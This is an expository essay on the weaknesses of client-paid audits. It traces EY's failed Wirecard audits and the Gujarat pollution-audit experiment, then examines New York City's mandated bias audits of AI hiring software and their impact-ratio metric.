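EY did not request documents directly from OCBC, the Singapore bank where the trustee supposedly kept the accounts, and has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). But those laws let a bank disclose a customer's information with the customer's written permission. EY could have made its audit opinion depend on the trustee giving that permission, which an honest trustee would have had little reason to refuse.

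### What EY accepted for 2014 and 2015

EY accepted weak evidence about the partners before the escrow accounts existed. In its audit for 2014, it asked a group of Wirecard's other debtors to confirm €11.3 million they owed, but they confirmed only 10%. For the other 90%, EY accepted internal memos from Marsalek. The partners confirmed much larger debts with no discrepancies.

PayEasy supposedly owed €62.5 million, 18% of all the money owed to Wirecard's group. As a further check, EY looked for actual payments and found one of €23 million, which had come from a company in Singapore rather than from PayEasy. An auditor noted that the payer was an unknown third party, but the files contain no record of any attempt to find out who it was.

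EY sent its forensic specialists to find out whether PayEasy existed. In March 2015 a colleague in Manila visited the address that Wirecard had provided and learned that PayEasy had moved out. PayEasy's website did not work and its phone line was always busy. The Philippine companies register still listed it but could not confirm whether it was active.

The answers came by email from a woman who identified herself as Carol Sy, PayEasy's financial controller. She wrote to Marsalek. He forwarded the first email to Wirecard's finance chief, Burkhard Ley, who forwarded it to EY, all in about half an hour. In it, she said the register's online records were out of date. Rödl & Partner found no sign that EY had checked any of this, and thought the doubt about PayEasy's existence might have been serious enough to affect the audit opinion. EY recorded "no objections" and signed in April 2015.

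The escrow accounts first mattered in the audit for 2015. EY's staff initially wrote that the money in them was not cash, because Wirecard had pledged it as security and could not freely spend it. A later memo reversed this on the grounds that Wirecard could replace the security with a bank guarantee within three months and so free the money. Treating the money as cash made Wirecard's balance sheet look much stronger, but the files contain no evidence that any bank had offered such a guarantee.

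The trustee, director of the small Singapore firm Citadelle, nearly exposed the accounts in March 2016. The Irish Times reports that people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate their stories, and that Wirecard's managers had to rush to explain a statement he had made. He then told EY that he did hold the cash. EY could have resolved the confusion by asking OCBC, but it accepted his second statement. In 2020, prosecutors in Singapore charged him with falsifying letters that confirmed such cash balances.

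Ten experienced accountants at EY wrote or approved all or part of the main memo on the partner business that month. Their reviews added less assurance than might be expected from ten people, because they were all reading an analysis based largely on statements by Wirecard's management.

### The warning from EY's Indian office

In 2015 Wirecard bought a group of Indian payment companies, known as Hermes, from a fund in Mauritius. Up to €110 million of the price depended on the companies meeting profit targets. In early summer 2016 a partner at EY India passed on allegations to EY in Germany that the fund had bought Hermes only months before selling it to Wirecard, that senior managers at Wirecard owned part of the fund, and that Hermes was inventing revenue to reach the targets. The partner also said that Hermes's finance chief had asked him what "personal compensation" he would expect for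 accepting the figures. A second EY India partner supported the account.

On September 8 Ley told EY and the supervisory board that he was willing to disclose his personal finances. He withdrew the offer four days later, the same day Wirecard's management board hired EY's forensic unit to investigate the allegations about senior management. The investigation was called Project Ring. Wirecard's managers therefore decided what data the investigators received and when, and by February 2017 they had still not produced a reliable set of transactions.

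On March 16, 2017, EY's audit partner told Ley in writing that Wirecard had not adequately proved some of its revenue for 2015 and 2016. On March 29 EY sent the two boards a list of more than 20 open questions and said it would qualify its opinion unless it got proper evidence. Wirecard planned to present its results on April 6.

Over the next week EY received mostly statements from the managers. Braun told the auditors on April 3 that the allegations seemed to come from a personal dislike between two people. A day later the forensic unit reported signs that someone had deliberately inflated profits at Hermes. The unit had not yet conducted interviews or reviewed emails on the other three allegations. The audit team explained away the eight accounting problems the unit had found, in seven cases citing what it had "understood" from discussions with the unit and the managers. For the alleged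 stake in the fund, it relied on signed denials from managers. One signatory was Wirecard's head of accounting, whom the whistleblower had accused of directing the false revenue.

On April 2, EY's auditors reviewed their assessment of Wirecard's risk in light of the whistleblower's claims and left it at "moderate". EY gave the unqualified opinion on April 5. Rödl & Partner concluded that EY had relied mainly on the word of people who might be under suspicion. EY had told the team in its planning slides for the audit that evidence from inside a company is less reliable than evidence from outsiders.

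Andersen helped to design Enron's transactions and understood them, whereas EY's auditors asked Wirecard many of the right questions and twice put their doubts in writing, but gave up when the company did not answer properly. They may have persuaded themselves that the answers were good enough. The planned results presentation also made a qualified opinion harder to issue, because the market would have learned at once that EY did not believe the accounts.

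### The audits for 2017 and 2018

Project Ring went on for another year. According to EY's records, Marsalek wanted to stop it in autumn 2017, and it ended in April 2018 without the interviews Wirecard had agreed to. The forensic unit told Wirecard's board that it had found transactions and connections that could support the allegations but neither proved nor disproved them. The audit team wrote that the project had produced no findings that affected the accounts, and EY signed again.

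Wirecard also based its revenue on the partners' reports, which had no invoice numbers, so nobody could match a payment to a particular bill. When a company's accounts depend on an outside firm's reports, the auditor is supposed to check that firm's controls. EY did so for SIX, a company that processed payments for Wirecard's bank. But Rödl & Partner found no sign in the files for 2014 to 2016 that EY had considered doing so for the partners, who mattered far more to the group's profits.

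EY had another warning before it issued its opinion on Wirecard's 2018 accounts in April 2019. On January 30, 2019, the Financial Times reported that a Wirecard executive was suspected of using forged contracts, and two days later that an outside law firm had found evidence of forgery. Christian Orth, a senior EY partner, told the inquiry that EY had reacted swiftly, according to The National's *EY partner says firm fell victim to criminals at Wirecard*. He said EY's review had found wrongdoing only by individuals in Singapore and no evidence against top managers in Germany.

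Wirecard was still reporting the trust money as cash. The Financial Times later reported that for the 2016, 2017 and 2018 accounts EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard, without checking with the bank, OCBC. A screenshot of a bank balance is weaker evidence than a printed statement, which is weaker than a letter from the bank. EY accepted the weakest of the three for a reported balance of around €1 billion by the end of 2018.

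### Journalists, short-sellers and BaFin

The Financial Times had been raising doubts about Wirecard since April 2015, in a series called "House of Wirecard". It pointed out that Wirecard's sales were growing by a fifth each year while customers' debts to it were growing by more than a third, which can mean that some sales aren't real. Short-sellers published accusations in February 2016 under the name Zatarra, and the German business magazine Manager Magazin followed a year later. EY apparently attributed the newspaper and magazine articles to journalists not understanding Wirecard's business.

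Short-sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. This gives them a strong reason to find fraud and an interest opposite to that of an auditor's client. They can also profit from spreading false rumours, and the German financial regulator, BaFin, focused on that danger. On February 18, 2019, it banned investors from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard for two months, its first such ban to protect a single company's shares. Munich prosecutors had passed on to BaFin a claim from Wirecard's side that journalists were trying to extort money from the company.

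In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint over suspected market manipulation against several short-sellers and two Financial Times reporters, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma. Prosecutors dropped the investigation of the reporters in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

BaFin had some grounds for looking into manipulation, because some traders seemed to have bet against Wirecard just before articles came out. But traders' advance knowledge of an article would not make it false. BaFin directly supervised only Wirecard's bank, since it had classed the parent company as a technology firm. German law required it to take questions about the group's accounts first to the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, a small private body without police powers. BaFin asked the panel in February 2019 to examine Wirecard's figures for the first half of 2018. The panel had not finished when Wirecard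 collapsed 16 months later.

*Finanzpolitischer Patriotismus* ("financial patriotism"; Landgraf, 2021) called Wirecard's long immunity despite so many warnings perhaps the greatest riddle of the affair. The title hints at an explanation, which is that Germany had few technology companies of that size and wanted this one to succeed. EY's audit opinions must also have helped protect Wirecard, because anyone who doubted the Financial Times could point out that one of the world's largest audit firms had checked and signed the accounts.

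The inquiry blamed both the auditor and the government, according to Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany's Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021). The inquiry's members disagreed about how to divide the blame. The Daily Herald quotes Cansel Kiziltepe, a Social Democrat, saying EY "could and should have noticed" the fraud. She was also defending the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, a fellow Social Democrat who was responsible for BaFin. BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, lost his job in early 2021.

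### KPMG's special audit and the collapse

In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal documents suggesting that many of the customers behind the partner business did not exist. Investors demanded an independent investigation, and Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, another of the four largest audit firms.

In its *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), dated April 27, KPMG said it could not establish whether the revenue from the partners between 2016 and 2018 was real, because it had not received the underlying transaction data. It also lacked sufficient evidence for about €1 billion in the escrow accounts. The Singapore trustee, whose role had ended in late 2019, would not cooperate. Days earlier, Wirecard had told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulated accounts, which was true but misleading. Wirecard's shares fell by about a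 quarter on the day it published the report.

Wirecard paid both KPMG and EY for their work. But KPMG had to address a specific accusation against Wirecard in public, and it could report missing evidence as a finding. It also had no earlier opinions on Wirecard's accounts to defend.

According to Wirecard, a new trustee had moved the money to two banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. EY was auditing the accounts for 2019 and this time had the banks themselves check the documents. In June both banks said the documents were forgeries and Wirecard was not their customer. The head of the Philippine central bank added that none of the €1.9 billion appeared to have entered the country's financial system. On June 18 Wirecard announced that EY could not find sufficient evidence that the money existed. The company filed for insolvency on June 25.

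### EY's defence

Orth told the inquiry that a group of criminals had "managed to deceive everyone – including us at EY". A serious argument supports this defence. Auditors, unlike criminal investigators, have no power to search offices or seize emails, and German standards let them assume that documents are genuine unless something suggests otherwise. Fraud is hardest to detect when senior managers take part and outsiders help them, because the auditor then receives false answers from several apparently independent people. At Wirecard, a trustee confirmed money that was not there, and someone answered questions on behalf of PayEasy. The insolvency administrator found a 2016 balance confirmation from Citadelle with visibly manipulated signatures, although that does not prove that EY's copy showed the manipulation.

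But bank confirmations are meant to guard against dishonest clients. They work even if every manager is lying, as long as the bank is honest and the auditor contacts it directly. Wirecard's helpers could forge a letter from a bank but could not control what its head office told EY. The conspiracy that EY describes was no larger in June 2020 than in the years before, yet it was exposed within days once the banks examined the documents.

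Bank confirmations can fail too. Both Philippine banks suspected junior employees of helping to produce the false documents, so a letter to a local branch might have drawn a false reply. An auditor reduces this risk by writing to the bank's central office. After its Indian partners' warning and the unanswered questions about PayEasy, EY also could no longer assume that documents were genuine.

The defence is weak for the escrow accounts, though it is stronger for the parts of the audit that involved judgment, such as whether to record revenue from a real partner as 5 or 3. According to The Irish Times, Markus Födisch, the presiding judge in Braun's trial, said in court that the affair would have come out more than a year earlier if EY had acted differently.

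### Sanctions and the 2021 reform

Germany's audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and banned it for two years from taking on new listed audit clients in Germany. People familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that APAS considered the audits at least negligent and in some cases grossly negligent. APAS did not find that EY had acted with criminal intent. EY dropped its appeal in 2024, saying it disagreed with some of the findings but wanted to end the proceedings.

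The finding on intent mattered far more to EY than the fine, because German law at the time capped an auditor's liability to a listed client at €4 million per audit unless the breach was intentional. The cap applied even if the auditor had been very careless. The Irish Times reports that EY was "rather pleased" with the outcome. APAS's findings do not bind courts or prosecutors, and Munich prosecutors were still investigating current and former EY partners in 2024.

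The liability cap also weakens the reputation argument, which depends on exposure doing serious harm to the auditor. The damages EY could owe for a negligent audit were tiny compared with what investors could lose, so nearly all the deterrent had to come from the risk of losing other clients. EY did lose a significant share of its business with Germany's largest companies. But like the rating agencies after 2008, it survived, and it hoped to win clients back when the ban expired in 2026.

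In 2021, Parliament passed the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act (FISG), which raised the cap on auditors' liability for audits of listed companies to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. The conduct that APAS reportedly found could have exposed EY to unlimited damages under the new rule, but the rule does not apply to the Wirecard audits. FISG also requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, a period they could previously extend. They must also have an audit committee, which Wirecard did not set up until 2019.

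FISG abolished the two-stage system for checking accounts and gave BaFin sole responsibility, with powers to search premises and question auditors. This should help when BaFin suspects a company, but it would have helped less in early 2019, when BaFin was more suspicious of Wirecard's critics than of Wirecard. The Act left the client paying the auditor, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had done in the United States.

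### The lawsuits against EY

Thousands of investors have sued EY. Because they had no contract with the auditor, they generally have to show that it harmed them intentionally, although German courts can infer intent from extreme recklessness. In 2022 a Munich court referred the questions their claims share to a model case, in which one ruling settles an issue for many claimants.

On February 28, 2025, the Bavarian Higher Regional Court excluded the claims against EY from the model case. According to Heuking's *Auditor liability in the Wirecard case* (2025), the old law on model cases covered only false information given to the capital market by those responsible for informing it. The court reasoned that EY had delivered its opinions to Wirecard, and that Wirecard had informed the market by publishing them. This is an odd result for investors, since an audit opinion is useful mainly because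 they can read it. Parliament added audit opinions to the law in 2024, but the old version still applied to this case.

The investors' lawyers announced an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, but the law firm Heuking thought it unlikely to succeed. The ruling did not decide whether EY's audits were adequate, and investors can still sue individually, as Deminor's *Bavarian Court Excludes EY from Wirecard Model Proceedings, Citing Jurisdictional Limits* points out. But each would have to pay separately for evidence and experts, a cost they could have shared in a model case.

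Wirecard's insolvency administrator is seeking €1.5 billion from EY for the company's creditors. If he proves only negligence, EY's liability for the five audits from 2014 to 2018 would be capped at €20 million in total, about 1.3% of that sum. To recover more, he needs evidence of what EY's auditors knew and thought at the time, much of which is in EY's files.

The Federal Court of Justice largely gave him access to EY's files on December 11, 2025. Heise's *Wirecard scandal* reports that EY must open its files for the financial years from 2016 on, including the papers from Project Ring. A lower court had let EY withhold internal working papers and notes of personal impressions, but the Federal Court found that EY had not justified withholding them. The claims to the 2014 and 2015 files had expired. Those files cover the search for PayEasy and the decision to count the escrow money as cash,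 although the Wambach report has already made many of their contents public.

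## The pollution audit experiment in Gujarat

The reforms that followed Enron, the subprime ratings and Wirecard left companies choosing and paying their own certifiers. In 2009 and 2010, researchers and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat tested an alternative. They randomly selected about half of the eligible industrial plants in two regions and stopped those plants from choosing and paying their own auditors, while the other half kept the existing system. Random selection avoided the main weakness of the bond-market studies, in which issuers and agencies had chosen each other. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

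### How plants bought their audits

Pollution audits in Gujarat began after farmers sued the state in 1995 over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The High Court responded by ordering the more polluting plants to submit an independent audit every year. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB), had about 20,000 plants to supervise and too few inspectors.

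Each plant hired its own audit firm. A team from the firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The safeguards were strict on paper. Every team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for a false report and void its reports on other plants. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

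Many auditors charged too little to have taken all the readings they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or $480 at the time, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Duflo and colleagues estimated that proper sampling and laboratory work cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study.

The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and hardly reviewed them. Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board had never done anything with them. The court refused in 2010 and told the board to put the data to "meaningful use", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

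DeAngelo's inequality predicts false reports in a market like this. The penalty for lying was severe, but the chance of exposure was close to zero because nobody repeated the measurements. A reputation for leniency could even attract more clients. But in a companion paper, the same researchers found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About nine in ten were textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 treated plants, which had to accept the assignment. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.

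The third change was to add independent back-checks. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same outlets and with the same methods, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits the colleges would repeat. If each visit had a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who made up the readings on ten visits would have had an 89% chance of at least one back-check (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

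A single mismatch is weak evidence of misreporting, because a plant's pollution changes from day to day. The researchers therefore gave each auditor a score. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, which measures how widely they varied. They averaged the results for water and air separately, then took the mean of the two averages. Because an honest auditor's differences tend to cancel out, a clearly negative score suggests that the auditor was lowering the readings.

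The fourth change came in the second year, when this score determined the auditors' pay. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the ordinary plants, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the board. This let the researchers measure how auditors behaved when they had no reason to expect a check.

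### Readings just below the limit

The readings for suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gases, are the most striking evidence of false reporting. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At ordinary plants, 73% of auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were above it. In the back-checks, 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

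The cluster of audit readings just below the limit was probably false, because the back-checks were widely scattered. If plants had spent just enough on filters to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet, the back-checks would have clustered there too. The back-checks also included more very low readings than the audits did. An auditor who wants to please a client has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier than it is, so some auditors probably wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

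The same gap appeared across all eight pollutants in the main analysis. The approximate shares of readings within the legal limit were:

| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Treated plants | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

At ordinary plants, about 44% of the true readings exceeded the limit, and auditors concealed roughly two-thirds of these violations. The four changes reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. A rise in reported readings above the limit matched most of the drop in those just below it.

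Plants may have caused some of the 29-point gap themselves, because they knew the date of an audit in advance and could run their filters harder that day, whereas the back-checks were unannounced. But treated plants also knew their audit dates, so this cannot explain why the gap was so much smaller for them.

Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors working under it still reported 39% of their particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

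### The same auditors in both groups

One possible explanation for these results is that the better terms attracted the honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues could test this because many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year.

When the same firm audited both treated and ordinary plants, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the treated ones, so cheating did not depend only on a firm's character. The difference across all firms was smaller, at 15 points, so a better selection of firms cannot explain it. Higher fees did not simply make firms rich enough to be honest either, because a firm working in both groups had the extra money whichever plant it was auditing.

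This comparison has two weaknesses. It follows firms, not individual auditors, so a firm might have sent its most careful team to the treated plants. The researchers also compared each firm's readings with back-checks, which they had for far fewer plants, and found a difference in the same direction that was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

Even so, the result weakens the case for judging auditors by their credentials, one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence. The firms in both groups had the same certificates, and a firm could report fairly truthfully on one plant while misleading the board about another in the same season.

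### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the treated plants. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The legal limit for biochemical oxygen demand, which measures how much oxygen a plant's waste will use up in a river, was 30 milligrams per litre. In the back-checks, waste water that was not going on to further treatment averaged 191. For this pollutant, a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the limit itself but would still leave the average plant far above it. This helps explain why plants in the treatment group polluted less but were not significantly more likely to comply.

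The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. They were also the most likely to be punished. The board's records from its own inspections show that it threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Plant owners apparently expected the board to treat a believable audit report the same way. If the board had had no record of punishing anyone, honest audits would have given them little reason to clean up.

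The cuts came from so few plants that the average cut is sensitive to extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real. They estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but the benefit estimate depends mostly on rough assumptions about the harm pollution does.

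### Which changes mattered

The researchers applied all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and argued that some would fail alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could keep the extra money or share it with the client. Back-checks would be weaker if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. An auditor assigned at random and paid 24,000 rupees could not afford to take the readings.

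The experiment offers some clues about the effects of individual parts of the treatment. At the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to ordinary plants. The bonus is the obvious explanation, but the researchers had also just shown auditors their first-year scores, and that alone could have frightened some of them. Tentative evidence also suggests that audit firms became more accurate at ordinary plants after a back-check at one of their clients, apparently because they realised that the colleges might check any plant.

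The results may not carry over easily to other markets. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers beforehand that Gujarat's ordinary audits were too poor to trust, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The researchers also raised the money for the treated audits, so a permanent scheme would need a levy or another source of funds. The two-year experiment may have been too short for back-checkers and auditors to start colluding. Around 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, a problem that changing auditors' incentives could not fix.

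Back-checks also require something a second person can measure soon afterwards. A second auditor can resample waste water within days, and could have asked a Singapore bank about Wirecard's balance just as quickly. An AAA rating is harder to back-check because it is a forecast, and a second analyst can only offer another one.

### Evidence from other paid inspectors

Studies of other inspectors have found similar results, although none described here assigned inspectors at random. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit and when the individual auditor had been there before. Brands may choose to pay for audits at factories they already suspect, which would explain some of the gap between factory-paid audits and others.

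Car emissions tests are a closer parallel, because drivers choose and pay the garage that tests their car. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Fitch's growth seems to have had a similar effect on bond ratings.

In an earlier study, Lamar Pierce and Jason Snyder (2008) followed inspectors who worked at more than one garage. The inspectors changed how often they passed cars to match each garage's habits. This supports the Gujarat finding at the level of individuals, whereas the experiment could compare only firms.

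### What Gujarat kept

The GPCB's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission to change the audits because the court had created them. The reform took effect on January 23, 2015, according to 3ie. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from the research centre behind the study, announced that the board would assign auditors at random and have their work double-checked.

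The board introduced random assignment and fixed fees, but in 2019, 3ie found that it had still not hired anyone to repeat measurements at the plants, and that its officials were reading through the audit reports themselves. Officials reading a report can spot a missing page or an impossible number, but they can't tell a made-up reading just below the limit from a real one. A former official said that "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable were taken up". 3ie suggested that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the delay.

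India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Its chapter *Other important issues*, in a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, states that some of the auditors' air readings did not match the board's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The auditors calculated the total quantity of pollution in only six reports, and got it wrong in five of those because they had mixed up units. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors.

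These findings show that random assignment had not made the reports reliable enough to go unchecked. The board had also lost much of its capacity to check them, because the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018. But the findings do not show that the reform failed. Some of the 26 reports covered power stations, refineries and steelworks, which are very different from the textile factories in the experiment, and CAG does not say whether the auditors' readings were too low or merely different.

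Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of the scheme, but as of 2019 they still let plants certify their own compliance. Neither state had a court order for independent audits or an existing group of auditors.

The national government issued its own Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. According to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, the rules require auditors to be assigned at random and a designated agency to monitor their performance. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, subject to written reasons and a senior official's approval. The article argues that this gives auditors' findings little authority, and suggests that officials review a random sample of audits instead. If the officials took their own measurements, this would be closer to the back-checks that Gujarat left out.

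The rules do not require anyone to publish the audit reports, so people living downstream of a plant cannot compare its audit with what they see in the river. CAG had criticised the same omission in Gujarat. In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said that companies with environmental permits must now submit an audit, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026), a story by the news agency ANI.

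## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software

Employers in New York City that use AI to screen job applicants must get an independent audit every year, as factories in Gujarat must. Since July 5, 2023, the city has enforced a ban on such software unless an outside auditor has compared how it treats people of different sexes and races. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), no government had required bias audits of commercial algorithms before. The employer or the software's vendor picks the auditor, and the job applicants, who are the public relying on the audit, have no say.

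### What the law requires

New York City requires bias audits under *Local Law 144 of 2021* and rules that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) adopted in 2023. The requirement covers software that scores, ranks or classifies applicants, or employees up for promotion, but only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Software meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If recruiters give the software's score the same weight as an interview, the employer does not need an audit.

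Most employers lease their hiring software. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for having it audited, but a vendor may commission one audit and share it with its customers. An employer that has already used the software may rely on a shared audit only if it gave the auditor its own data.

An auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the software, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, because otherwise no paid auditor would qualify. The city does not license or approve auditors, whereas anyone who audits a listed American company must register with the PCAOB.

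The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with its date, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. They can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. The law gives rejected applicants no new right to sue.

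### The impact ratio

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 40 of the men and 14 of the women. The selection rates are 20% and 14%. The rules then require this calculation:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

For women it is 0.14/0.20, or 0.70. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

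Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination. The software in the example has a ratio below 0.80 but would have reached it by advancing just two more women, so the ratio can be unreliable when few people apply.

Local Law 144 has no pass mark. In one example from the city's rules, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives above-median scores to 75% of Hispanic men and 25% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could post that number and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Other laws against discrimination would still apply, and the posted number might help someone bring a case under them.

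The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software picks good candidates. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 if enough people applied, and software that reliably found the best workers might score 0.70. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that under civil rights law, the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination. A New York bias audit doesn't have to address that question.

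The ratio can also miss a lot of bias. If the software gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, which may be far from the employer's own cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

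Shared audits can hide a bad result in the same way. Suppose one employer's software advances 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, while at a smaller employer the same software advances 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women. The smaller employer's ratio is 0.33, but the pooled ratio is 0.94, and both employers can post the pooled figure. City guidance does not require employers that share an audit to be hiring for similar jobs.

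The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity. In 2023, the EEOC settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit that met only New York's minimum requirements would not have tested for age bias.

### The data that auditors get

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working under the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective system of auditing. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law was so open to interpretation that a dishonest company could cherry-pick its data or comply in name only.

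City guidance lets an employer restrict the data to one region or period, although the audit should explain why. A client can therefore seek a better number without asking the auditor to falsify anything. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who asks for more access or evidence than the client wants to give risks losing the work to a less demanding competitor.

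Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the city forbids auditors to infer it. The summary only has to report how many people are missing from the calculation. Suppose 40 of 200 men and 17 of 100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.85, and the software also rejects 30 people who did not state their sex. The true ratio is 0.65 if all 30 were women and 0.98 if they were all men. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that missing data like this could often hide a ratio below 0.80.

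Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In one of the city's examples, an auditor could therefore skip the ratio for Native Americans, who are 41 of 2,584 applicants. If an employer has too little data for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor can use test data instead, but the city has set no standards for producing it.

Some auditors consider the required test too narrow. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practitioners who conduct such audits, argues that purely mathematical tests for bias are not enough. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm Eticas built software to automate the New York audits, report problems with the metrics, the groups covered and the reliability of the data. Firms like these would earn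 more from a broader audit, but Gerchick and colleagues, who did not sell audits, found many of the same faults.

### Who posted an audit

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, in 44 reports. About 2% of the Fortune 500 had posted one. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some companies had erased earlier results by posting a new audit at the same web address.

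These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer that has posted nothing may not use such software, may have decided that its software doesn't count, or may not have heard of the law. It may also have bought an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law does not cover. Even two employers with identical software can have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. If a listed company filed accounts without an audit opinion, outsiders would know it had broken the rules, because listed companies are known to need one.

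Some employers may have responded to the law by giving up the software. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that the law had made some employers cautious about using such tools. Outsiders would see no published audit from employers that stopped using them, either.

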